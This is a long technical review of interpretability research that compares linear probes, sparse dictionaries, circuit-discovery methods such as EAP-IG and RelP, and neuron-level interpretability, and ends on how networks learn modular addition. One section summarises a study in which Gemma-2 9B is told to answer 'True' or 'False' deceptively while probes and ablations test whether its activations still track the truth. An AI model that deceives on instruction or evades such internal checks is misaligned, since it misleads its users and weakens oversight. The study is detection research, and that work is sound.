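Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to training data that didn't determine which latents should carry over to new conditions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the linear probes learned from the same examples and often transferred better. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind results, argues that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how well a dictionary decomposes activations. Even with a perfect dictionary, he argues, a sparse probe might generalise no better than an ordinary one. His objection is a good reason not to judge dictionaries by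 these results, but the results still show that k doesn't account for all the differences between the two methods.

The labels can be wrong too. While studying CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where the latent's activity didn't match the label looked ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models classify 1,000 sentences, and the majority classification differed from the label for 25% of them.

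The single latent, a 128-latent probe and a linear probe were about equally accurate overall when judged by these votes. On the sentences where the votes contradicted CoLA, the single latent did best and the linear probe did worst, probably because all three learned from CoLA's faulty labels and the classifiers with more weights could copy more of the errors. Since overall accuracy was similar, the single latent must have made more mistakes on the other sentences. Which of the three is the best explanation depends on whether the target is CoLA's labels or English grammar, and changing k doesn't settle which target to use.

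### What a probe detects and what the model uses

None of these scores shows whether the model uses the concept. Joshi and colleagues classify claims about such use with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and their example is a model that refuses some requests.

An accurate probe supports an associational claim, that the activations at some layer predict refusal. An ablation can support an interventional claim, that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is about one case, for example that a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt where a jailbreak succeeded.

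The activations can predict refusal without causing it if an earlier layer affects both. An average effect over many prompts doesn't establish what would have happened on a particular prompt. Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, which makes counterfactual claims easier to test than in most sciences. But Joshi and colleagues point out that the answer still depends on what else the experimenter holds fixed.

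In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half were judged open to a stronger reading than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how readers interpret common verbs such as "encodes", so it measures loose wording more than false findings.

Raising k improves the answer only to the associational question. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the latents behind an accurate probe also drive a model's answers. They gave the chat version of Gemma-2 9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A probe on layer 20 ranked true statements above false ones 98% of the time.

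They then ranked the 16,384 latents of a dictionary first by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. They measured sensitivity as the average size of the gradient of the gap between the "True" and "False" logits. The top 100 latents in the two rankings had 12 in common, where about 0.6 would be expected by chance, so the rankings are related, but weakly.

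The researchers also ablated sets of 16 latents and recorded how often the answer changed and how far the probe's score moved. For one set, an algorithm picked latents that together reproduced the probe's score, accounting for how active each one was.

| Latents ablated | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to reproduce the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
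| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

All five sets contain 16 latents, so the number of latents can't explain the differences. Latents high in both rankings changed twice as many answers as the most aligned latents but moved the probe's score less than a third as far. Either set could be the better explanation, depending on whether it has to account for the answer or for the score.

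The latents most aligned with the probe nevertheless lie off the frontier, because the set chosen to reproduce the probe's score did better for both purposes. Alignment does not measure how active a latent is, and a latent that points the same way as the probe but is rarely active contributes little to the score or the answer.

The results are more favourable to probes than the paper's title suggests. Removing the probe's entire direction from the activations changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the model's behaviour. The 16 latents that best reproduced the probe's score had nearly as large an effect. However, the probe's important latents could not be found from its weights alone, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge.

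The evidence is also limited to one main task, model, layer and dictionary. When the researchers ranked latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared latents changing 12.2% of answers and probe-only latents 8.5%. Nearly all the changes in one test were from "True" to "False", so the ablation biased the model toward answering "False" and didn't make it honest.

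An appendix to the paper presents another problem for the single-parameter claim. The researchers trained several logistic regression probes on the same task, with different penalties on large weights. All of them were at least 98% accurate on the training data, but only about four of the 30 most important latents for the most heavily penalised probe were among the top 30 for the unpenalised one. This looks like a failure of the equal-resolution test, since the lists are the same length and the probes are similarly accurate. However, it may only show that several directions separate the labels equally well and that each probe found one of them.

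Dictionaries have a similar gap between detection and control. Mueller and colleagues took the latent that best detected each property in their generated sentences and set it to five times its highest normal strength. They used probes on the model's final layer to see which properties changed. The intended property usually changed, but with a TopK dictionary for Gemma-2 2B, the effect on it was on average only 0.45 times the combined effect on all the unrelated properties.

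That ratio overstates the interference because its denominator adds up seven to nine separate effects. The average unrelated effect was perhaps a quarter to a third the size of the intended one. But the same latents had looked cleanly separated when the researchers measured only what the latents detected. Changing two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the interference came from each latent affecting several properties, not from interactions between latents.

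### Tracing a probe back to its parts

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tried to join the two kinds of explanation by finding the computations that produce a probe's score. They used a transcoder, a kind of sparse dictionary that reproduces the output of a model's blocks of neurons instead of rebuilding its activations. If researchers replace those blocks with a transcoder and hold attention fixed for a given prompt, they can calculate how much each latent contributes to later ones. These contributions form a graph that leads to a final number.

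That number is normally the logit of the next token, which can miss a concept that the model has detected but not yet expressed. For example, if a report quotes a toxic message and then says that the platform had it "removed", the word "removed" doesn't show how the model detected the toxicity. Palit and colleagues therefore used the probe's score instead. Their probe's direction was the difference between the average activations of examples with and without the concept, so it is closely related to a concept activation vector.

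For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token. They then ablated the latents that appeared in only one of the two. These are the results for Gemma-2 2B:

| Concept | Probe's score before ablation | Score without probe-only latents | Next token changed | Score without token-only latents | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
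| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |

(The reasoning probe gave these prompts negative scores to begin with, so for that concept a weaker signal means a score closer to zero.)

For toxicity and sentiment, removing probe-only latents greatly reduced the score but never changed the next token, while removing token-only latents had the opposite effect. The graphs also shared many latents, which affected both the score and the next token. Removing these shared latents lowered the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed the next token in 67% of cases.

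Palit and colleagues conclude that a model's internal concepts and its outputs depend on separable mechanisms. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it tested only the next token, and a model could detect toxicity at one token and use that information several words later. The token-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets, which may account for part of their effect on the output. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B, the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, and removing the probe-only latents did not change the score.

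Tracing also helps to show what a probe has learned, since a probe's name can mislead just as a latent's label can. One of the most informative latents for truthfulness was active on the names of cities and countries, probably because many false statements in the data put a city in the wrong country. A latent that appeared in 71 of the reasoning graphs was active on comparisons such as "formal or casual". The most informative latent for sentiment was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to have detected the kind of text rather than the opinion.

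Across layers and concepts, a model that used only structural measurements of the graphs predicted probe accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91. In layers where the probe was accurate, a few latents tended to carry most of the influence. An accurate probe may therefore often have a short explanation, although this pattern was clearer for toxicity than for truthfulness.

A complete list of active latents includes both the probe-only and the token-only ones, so a defender of the single-parameter claim could reply that each graph is part of one more detailed explanation. But the order in which latents join that list depends on the fidelity target, as the best one-bit report did in the three-bit example. Removing about 347 token-only latents changed the next token every time but changed the toxicity score by less than 1%, so an explanation of that score would include them only at the finest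 resolution.

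## Circuits for the same behaviour

Comparing circuits is simpler in one respect than comparing probes with dictionaries, because circuit researchers nearly always measure fidelity to the same thing, the model's output. They pick a behaviour, rank the model's connections by their effect on it, and keep as many as they need. The number they keep works much like a resolution parameter, so two circuits for one behaviour should differ only in how much detail they include.

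### How edge attribution patching finds a circuit

Each attention head and each block of neurons takes the current activation as input and adds its output to that activation. Later components can therefore use the outputs of earlier ones, and researchers treat each such connection as an edge in a graph. For GPT-2 small, the graph has 156 components (144 heads and 12 blocks of neurons) and 32,491 edges.

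To measure one edge's effect, a researcher runs the model on a clean sentence, such as the one about Mary and John, and on a corrupted version with the names swapped. The researcher then repeats the clean run with that edge carrying its value from the corrupted run, and records how much the logit gap between "Mary" and "John" changes. Testing every edge this way would take 32,491 extra runs per sentence.

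Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. The score of the edge from component u to component v is

score(u → v) = (z − z′) · g,

where z and z′ are u's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, and g is the gradient of the logit gap with respect to v's input. If the two outputs differ by 0.5 in some direction, and the gap grows by 2 logits per unit in that direction, the estimated effect is 1 logit. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so a common version called EAP-IG averages it over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

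The researcher keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores and gives all the others their corrupted values. Faithfulness follows Mueller and colleagues' formula with the corrupted run in place of the empty circuit, so a circuit scores 0% if its logit gap matches the corrupted run's and 100% if it matches the clean run's. The meaning of a percentage depends on this baseline. If swapping the names exactly reverses the model's preference, a circuit with no preference scores 50%, and one that scores 70% recovers only 40% of the normal logit gap. A circuit that recovers 87% of the gap, as Wang and colleagues' did, would score 93.5%.

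### Two versions of GPT-2 small

If rate means the same thing for every method, a model that looks simple when analysed with a sparse dictionary should also have small circuits. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this on two versions of GPT-2 small. Both started from the published model and trained on the same additional billion tokens, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an algorithm looks for small changes to the input that increase the model's error, and the model learns to predict well despite them. Both versions still solved more than 99% of IOI sentences.

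Elimadi trained a dictionary of 12,288 latents on each version, with an average of 32 active per token. The adversarially trained version looked simpler. Its dictionary had a 2.65% lower reconstruction error, and 26% fewer latents were active at the relevant positions in IOI sentences (1,196, compared with 1,612 for the standard version).

Elimadi then used EAP-IG to find IOI circuits in both versions. The table gives the smallest number of edges that reached each level of faithfulness.

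| Faithfulness | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard version needs fewer edges at 70% faithfulness but many more at 90% and 95%, so neither version has the smaller circuit in general. One number can't summarise the comparison either. The standard version scores better on area under the faithfulness curve, 0.87 to 0.60, even though it needs eight times as many edges at 95%.

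Crossing curves are consistent with rate-distortion theory, which allows the frontiers of two sources to cross. A picture with a few bold shapes and a lot of faint noise takes few bits to copy roughly but many to copy exactly. A picture with more shapes and no noise takes more bits than the first to copy roughly but fewer to copy exactly. Which picture is simpler therefore depends on how accurate the copy must be. Elimadi's result supports the resolution view to this extent, but it compares two networks, whereas the single-parameter claim is about rival explanations of a single network.

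The latents don't show the same crossing. Elimadi estimated each latent's contribution to the logit gap and counted how many latents it took to reach a given share of the total. The adversarially trained version needed fewer at every level: 43 against 48 for half the total, 163 against 193 for 80%, and 276 against 343 for 90%. (These are shares of estimated contributions, not faithfulness.) Latents and edges therefore rank the two versions in the same order at high faithfulness but in opposite orders at 70%, so the common-scale test fails at least partly.

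The failure is less clear than it looks in the table. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, and at 85% or above the adversarially trained version never needs more edges than the standard one. The tie at 85% is also uninformative, because Elimadi tested only certain sizes, including 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Both true values lie between 512 and 1,000, so a difference of 26% could easily go unnoticed. The 70% result didn't hold for a second pair of models trained on different text, where the adversarially trained version needed 512 edges and the standard one 1,000.

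The advantage at 95% is much more stable. It appeared in that second pair and in all four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks. The fourfold gap at 90% depends more on the exact threshold, because the standard version had already reached 89% with 2,000 edges.

Adding edges can also make a circuit worse. In the adversarially trained version, the best 2,000 edges gave a faithfulness of 97%, but the best 4,000, which include those 2,000, gave only 92%. The larger circuit fails the frontier test because the smaller one is both shorter and more accurate. This may be because EAP-IG scores each edge separately and keeps edges with strong effects, whether helpful or harmful. The edge counts are therefore the smallest that this algorithm found, and better circuits may exist.

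### What counts as the same circuit

The equal-resolution test requires a method for deciding whether two circuits agree. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) studies how much the choice of method matters, using an artificial task in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The model reads a short list of known facts and a goal, then must write the next command in the proof. For example, given proofs of p and q, it should combine them into a proof of "p and q". A compound task might ask for "(p and q) or r", which takes two rules. Sheng and Fu wrote the rules and randomised the names and irrelevant facts, so they knew what each task required.

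Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit. The core circuit is a compact set of neurons and attention outputs that still gives the right command when everything else is ablated. The extended support graph adds the components that read, route and write information around these. To build the fixed-loss pruning graph, an algorithm ranks the components and keeps the shortest list whose error stays within a chosen limit. Each could reasonably be called "the circuit", but they contain different kinds of parts. Sheng and Fu measured each circuit's size as a fraction of its own set of possible parts, and didn't compare these fractions across circuits.

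Their main comparison is between an ordinary model and one trained with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. For the top ten groups of connections in each circuit, the average overlap on proofs that both models got right was 0.163, or about three shared groups out of ten, compared with 0.155 expected by chance. For the top ten attention heads, the overlap was 0.666, or about eight out of ten.

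Tie-breaking inflated the overlap in heads, which made the results match the pattern a resolution parameter would produce. Heads are a coarser unit than connections, so two models might use the same heads but wire them differently. Many heads had tied scores, however, and the software took them in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. A separate analysis without ties gave 0.006, about what choosing ten of the 1,024 heads at random would give.

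The low overlap between the two models' circuits can't show that equally good circuits for one network disagree, because the two models may work differently. Sheng and Fu also extracted circuits twice from the same model. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.78–0.80, but chance alone would give 0.75–0.77 in the sparse model, so an overlap score is hard to interpret without its chance level.

Sheng and Fu's results on circuit size resemble Elimadi's. They ranked models with different training histories by the size of their pruning graphs, and the ranking changed when they relaxed the required fidelity by raising the error budget from 0.04 to 0.08. At each budget they tried, two ways of representing attention in the graph gave the same ranking.

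### Two methods on the same model

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) comes closer to an equal-resolution test. It covers five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. For each example, Li and Subramani scored every component with EAP-IG and with a newer method, relevance patching (RelP), and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components that were kept for at least half of its examples.

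Circuits that the two methods found for the same model and task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 37% of their components. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. When Li and Subramani repeated the comparison between methods with individual neurons as the units, the overlap was 0.16.

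These circuits come from the same size setting, but Li and Subramani didn't show that they are equally faithful. They ablated each circuit and measured how much the model's accuracy dropped. This tests whether the circuit is necessary, but not whether it can reproduce the behaviour alone. One method may find worse circuits. The two lists would then differ because one is further from the frontier, and the difference wouldn't refute the single-parameter claim.

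Li and Subramani mainly studied how circuits behave at different levels of detail. They measured consistency as the share of each example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by comparing how much accuracy on a task dropped when they ablated its own circuit with how much it dropped when they ablated other tasks' circuits.

| Unit and method | Median consistency | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
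|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and blocks recur from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their task, but few of the neurons recur across examples. This looks like a trade-off in resolution, in which coarse units miss what distinguishes tasks and fine units capture details of single examples.

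The small number of components partly explains why circuits for different tasks overlap. Gemma-2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are blocks of neurons. A circuit with 10% of the components has about 23, and EAP-IG filled its Gemma circuits almost entirely with blocks. Any two selections of 23 blocks from 26 must share at least 20, so these circuits could not differ much between tasks. In Llama-3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the beginning-of-text marker.

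The fine circuits also leave out part of what the coarse ones contain. Selected neurons can be merged into blocks, since every neuron belongs to one, but no group of neurons merges into an attention head. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI consists of heads, which probably explains why ablating the neuron circuit for IOI didn't reduce accuracy on that task. The neuron circuit fails the refinement test because the researchers left heads out of the candidates.

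Sheng and Fu found unusually specific components in their sparse model. They ablated the components that belonged to a compound task's circuit but not to the circuits for its simple steps. Accuracy on compound proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on simple proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. Training most weights to be zero may make it easier to separate one task's circuit from another's.

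### More than one faithful circuit

Two equally short and equally faithful circuits may have no parts in common. Sheng and Fu cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who penalised overlap while searching for circuits and found structurally distinct ones that were faithful for the same task. Sheng and Fu also cite an earlier paper by Méloux and others (2025) on the same problem in small networks.

This can happen when a network has redundant units. Suppose units h₁ and h₂ both detect that a name occurs twice, and the network gives the right answer if either is active. A circuit containing only h₁ reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does one containing only h₂. Both circuits have a rate of one unit and no distortion, but their overlap is zero. An experimenter who ablates h₁ alone would see no change in the behaviour and might conclude that h₁ does nothing.

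In the earlier example of a tie, where an activation consists of 16a and 16b, a finer explanation includes both terms because each reduces the error. Here, adding h₂ to a circuit that already contains h₁ makes it longer but no more faithful. For every positive λ, the selected circuit therefore contains one unit and omits the other. Lowering λ can't reconcile the two circuits, although the statement "either unit is enough" is true and covers both.

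A researcher could select the full pair by also requiring completeness, meaning that ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour. But completeness is a different fidelity target, and other proposed criteria of faithfulness would also change the answer. Redundant components like these seem to be common in language models. Elimadi cites evidence from several model families that later components often compensate for an ablated one.

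*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem in statistical terms, treating an explanation as a parameter that researchers estimate from a record of the model's computations. A parameter is identifiable if enough evidence would single out one value. If the only evidence is that the circuit preserves the right answer, h₁ and h₂ are equally good estimates, and testing more sentences won't help. Ablating both units together would provide the missing evidence.

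How far this undermines the single-parameter claim depends on what a researcher takes the rival circuits to show. h₁ and h₂ are each enough to produce the answer, so both circuits are correct as claims about sufficiency. But a researcher who reads the h₁ circuit as the model's mechanism comes close to claiming that the model uses h₁ and not h₂, which is false. The claim that none of the rivals need be wrong therefore holds only if they are read as claims about sufficiency, and even then the two circuits differ in something other than resolution.

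### Circuits made of neurons

Circuit researchers also have to choose what a circuit's parts are. Many use dictionary latents because single neurons seemed too polysemantic and neuron circuits seemed to need far more parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the difference in size came mostly from how earlier researchers had made the comparison.

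A block of neurons first uses a nonlinear function to compute a long list of numbers, one for each neuron. It then multiplies this list by a matrix to get a shorter list, which it adds to the activation. Earlier comparisons treated the numbers in the shorter list as the neurons, but each of these is a mixture of thousands of real neurons. Arora and colleagues used the longer list. The nonlinear function applies to each coordinate of that list separately, so the network's computation distinguishes these coordinates from other directions.

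The circuits were tested on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the next word after "The athlete that the managers like" should be "does", not "do". Using the longer list made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness. Integrated gradients, a method related to EAP-IG, still gave somewhat larger circuits for neurons than for latents. Switching to RelP closed the remaining gap. RelP treats the model as locally linear by holding its attention patterns, normalisation and gates fixed, and it needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

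RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting tested. This supports the suspicion that Li and Subramani's two methods produced different circuits partly because one was further from the frontier. It doesn't establish this for Li and Subramani's tasks, because nobody compared those circuits at equal faithfulness.

Latents are no more concise than neurons when measured in bits. The 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B contain 458,752 neurons, so naming one takes about 19 bits. The dictionaries in this comparison have 32,768 latents per layer, so naming one among all 32 layers takes 20 bits. A circuit of 200 units would take about 3,760 bits with neurons and 4,000 with latents, before counting the token positions. Neurons also require no dictionary and leave no reconstruction error.

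Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the name of a capital. An earlier study had used a type of transcoder on another model and found the same six groups. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state.

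Two studies that used different units reached a similar account of the reasoning, from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They agree at the level of groups, which fits the idea that different fine descriptions can share a coarse summary. But people chose the groups with the earlier categories in mind, using 23 of the 257 neurons, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an automatic match would be.

### Are neurons already interpretable?

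Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire go further and argue that single neurons are mostly easy to understand. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative.) Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and its audits preliminary.

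The essay attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons expanding from one concept to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step makes sense.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons for each token increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant computational role. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, though the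 test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random text. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

The number of jobs a neuron has and the pruning result both depend on how much detail researchers ask for. Cammarata notes that a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The neuron has one job if researchers ignore weak activations and several related jobs if they include them. A single resolution parameter works well here because moving the threshold makes the description longer or shorter, and each longer version contains the shorter ones.

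Pruning also shows why rate needs a precise definition. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. The share also fell and the number also rose in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models. At the same percentage increase in loss, larger models therefore look simpler if rate means the share of neurons needed, but more complex if it means the number.

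Goodfire's low figure is partly due to the choice of model and to what the researchers counted. Tigges and colleagues left alone one expert that is active for every token. inneratom-ai found that when this expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%, and needs 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. Mixture-of-experts neurons also seem to be easier to interpret than others. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) used k-sparse probes and found them consistently less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary models, with a bigger difference when fewer experts were active.

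Some of that clarity may come from the router, the part of the model that assigns tokens to experts. If the router sends an expert mostly tokens of one kind, the expert's neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective as with the router's groups. inneratom-ai hadn't run this check on the model Goodfire tested.

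Another objection is that the descriptions of neurons may depend on which texts the researchers used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that a good explanation of a neuron should predict what it does in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. The post reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that the descriptions would fail. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

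If a neuron has a second function that the test text never triggers, the best description at any resolution omits that function, just as it omits *a* in the three-bit example when *a* is 1 in every sentence. A researcher who then tests the neuron on jailbreaks might find a gap in a description that looked complete.

A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on whether the description covers its input or its output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by the texts that activate it, this neuron is polysemantic, but it has the same effect on the output each time. An automatic description of those texts didn't mention John. In Shone and Dunlap's samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in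 at most about 1% of cases. This result is compatible with Cammarata's view of neurons and with many older observations of polysemanticity, because they concern different things.

### Resolution or coordinates?

Neurons and latents could be coarse and fine views of one computation, or they could be two coordinate systems for it. For example, a map can use north–south and east–west axes or two diagonal ones. Neither choice gives more detail, and converting between them loses no information.

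Superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic because the concepts lie at right angles to each other but are not aligned with the neurons. For example, two neurons could represent concepts A and B by computing A + B and A − B. A perfect dictionary would have A and B themselves as its latents.

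| Concepts present | Latent A | Latent B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both neurons respond to both concepts, so both are polysemantic. Together they still contain exactly the same information as the two latents, since A is half the sum of the neurons and B is half their difference. Merging the latents or dropping one of them can't produce neuron 2, which subtracts one concept from the other. So the refinement test fails in both directions at zero distortion, although neither description is wrong.

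The choice of coordinates still affects the rate. If A and B each occur in 10% of cases, independently of each other, an average of 0.20 latents and 0.37 neurons are active, so latents give the shorter description. If both occur together in 40% of cases and each occurs alone in 5%, the averages are 0.90 latents and 0.60 neurons, so neurons give the shorter description. Which coordinates lie closer to the frontier therefore depends on the data, not on λ.

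Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma-2 2B with dictionary latents as the units. Ablating a task's own circuit removed 28.3% more of the original accuracy than ablating other tasks' circuits. This gap was 29.7% for neurons and about zero for heads and blocks. Latent circuits were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits. Moving from blocks to neurons greatly changed both the accuracy gap and consistency, as one would expect from a change in resolution, since each block contains its neurons. Moving from neurons to latents changed little. These results, together with Arora and colleagues' circuits of similar size and faithfulness, make neurons and latents look more like different coordinates at a similar resolution.

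Resolution is relevant to neurons, because larger networks seem to have more specific ones. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. This resembles feature splitting in dictionaries, but a researcher who studies an existing network can't choose how many neurons it has. The researcher can choose how many latents a dictionary has, although those latents vary with the random seed.

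A more direct test would check, within one network, whether groups of latents add up to single neurons or groups of neurons add up to single latents. The "John" neuron would be a good candidate. If a dictionary has one latent for the password cracker and another for the Gospel, and their combined effect on the output matches the neuron's, the neuron is a coarser unit. If reproducing the neuron takes dozens of latents with positive and negative weights, just as reproducing neuron 2 takes a subtraction, the neuron and the latents differ in their coordinates.

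## Two disputes about how networks add numbers

Addition is easier to study than most of what language models do, because people know the right answers and several ways of reaching them. Even so, researchers have twice reached conflicting explanations of how networks add. One dispute concerns small networks trained on a restricted kind of addition, and the other, language models that learned ordinary addition from text.

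### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number n. On a clock face n is 12, so 8 + 7 = 3. Small networks that learn this task place each number a on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)).

The frequency f is the number of times the points go round the circle as a rises from 0 to n. A network typically uses three to eight frequencies, each with its own circle.

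Nanda and others (2023) proposed what came to be called the clock account, in which the network adds angles. With f = 1, the number 8 lies at 240° and 7 at 210°. Their sum is 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to multiply them. In this account, the attention heads do this, using cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and the matching formula for the sine. The coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7. The new cosine is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the new sine is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and the point (0, 1) lies at 90°.

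Zhong and others (2023) argued that some networks, especially those with fixed attention, average the two points. The midpoint of 8 and 7 is (−0.68, −0.68), which lies at 225°, half of 450°. The sum 1 + 2 also equals 3, but its midpoint lies directly opposite, at 45°. The midpoints of all sums with the answer 3 fall on the line through the centre at this angle, so in this "pizza" account the network has to give opposite slices of the disc the same answer. Doubling the angle achieves this, since 225° and 45° both double to 90°.

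The two accounts differ on whether the gap between a and b affects the signal. In a clock network, the point stays on the rim whatever the gap, but in a pizza network, the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(πf(a − b)/n)|. This is 0.97 for 8 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 5, which has the same answer, and it is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7. The signal therefore weakens as the numbers move apart, and other frequencies have to handle the pairs whose midpoints land near the centre.

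### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes clocks and pizzas as two versions of one procedure. The procedure resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Since 12 = 3 × 4, one can find 8 + 7 on a 12-hour clock by dividing 15 by 3 and by 4, which leaves remainders of 0 and 3. The first remainder limits the answer to 0, 3, 6 or 9, and the second limits it to 3, 7 or 11, so the answer is 3. Sets such as {0, 3, 6, 9}, whose members share a remainder, are called cosets.

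A neuron can pick out a coset if its activity follows a wave. With n = 12, a wave of frequency 4 repeats every three numbers, so it is equally high at 0, 3, 6 and 9. If n is a prime number such as 59, no frequency can do this exactly. A wave of frequency 20 repeats every 2.95 numbers. It is highest at 0, slightly lower at 3 and 56, lower again at 6 and 53, and negative at 1 and 2. McCracken and colleagues call the set of numbers where the wave is high an approximate coset.

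They model the network's score for a candidate answer k as

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n), summed over the m frequencies it has learned.

The right answer gets 1 from every frequency, while a wrong one usually gets a high value from some and a low value from others. If the m frequencies are random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

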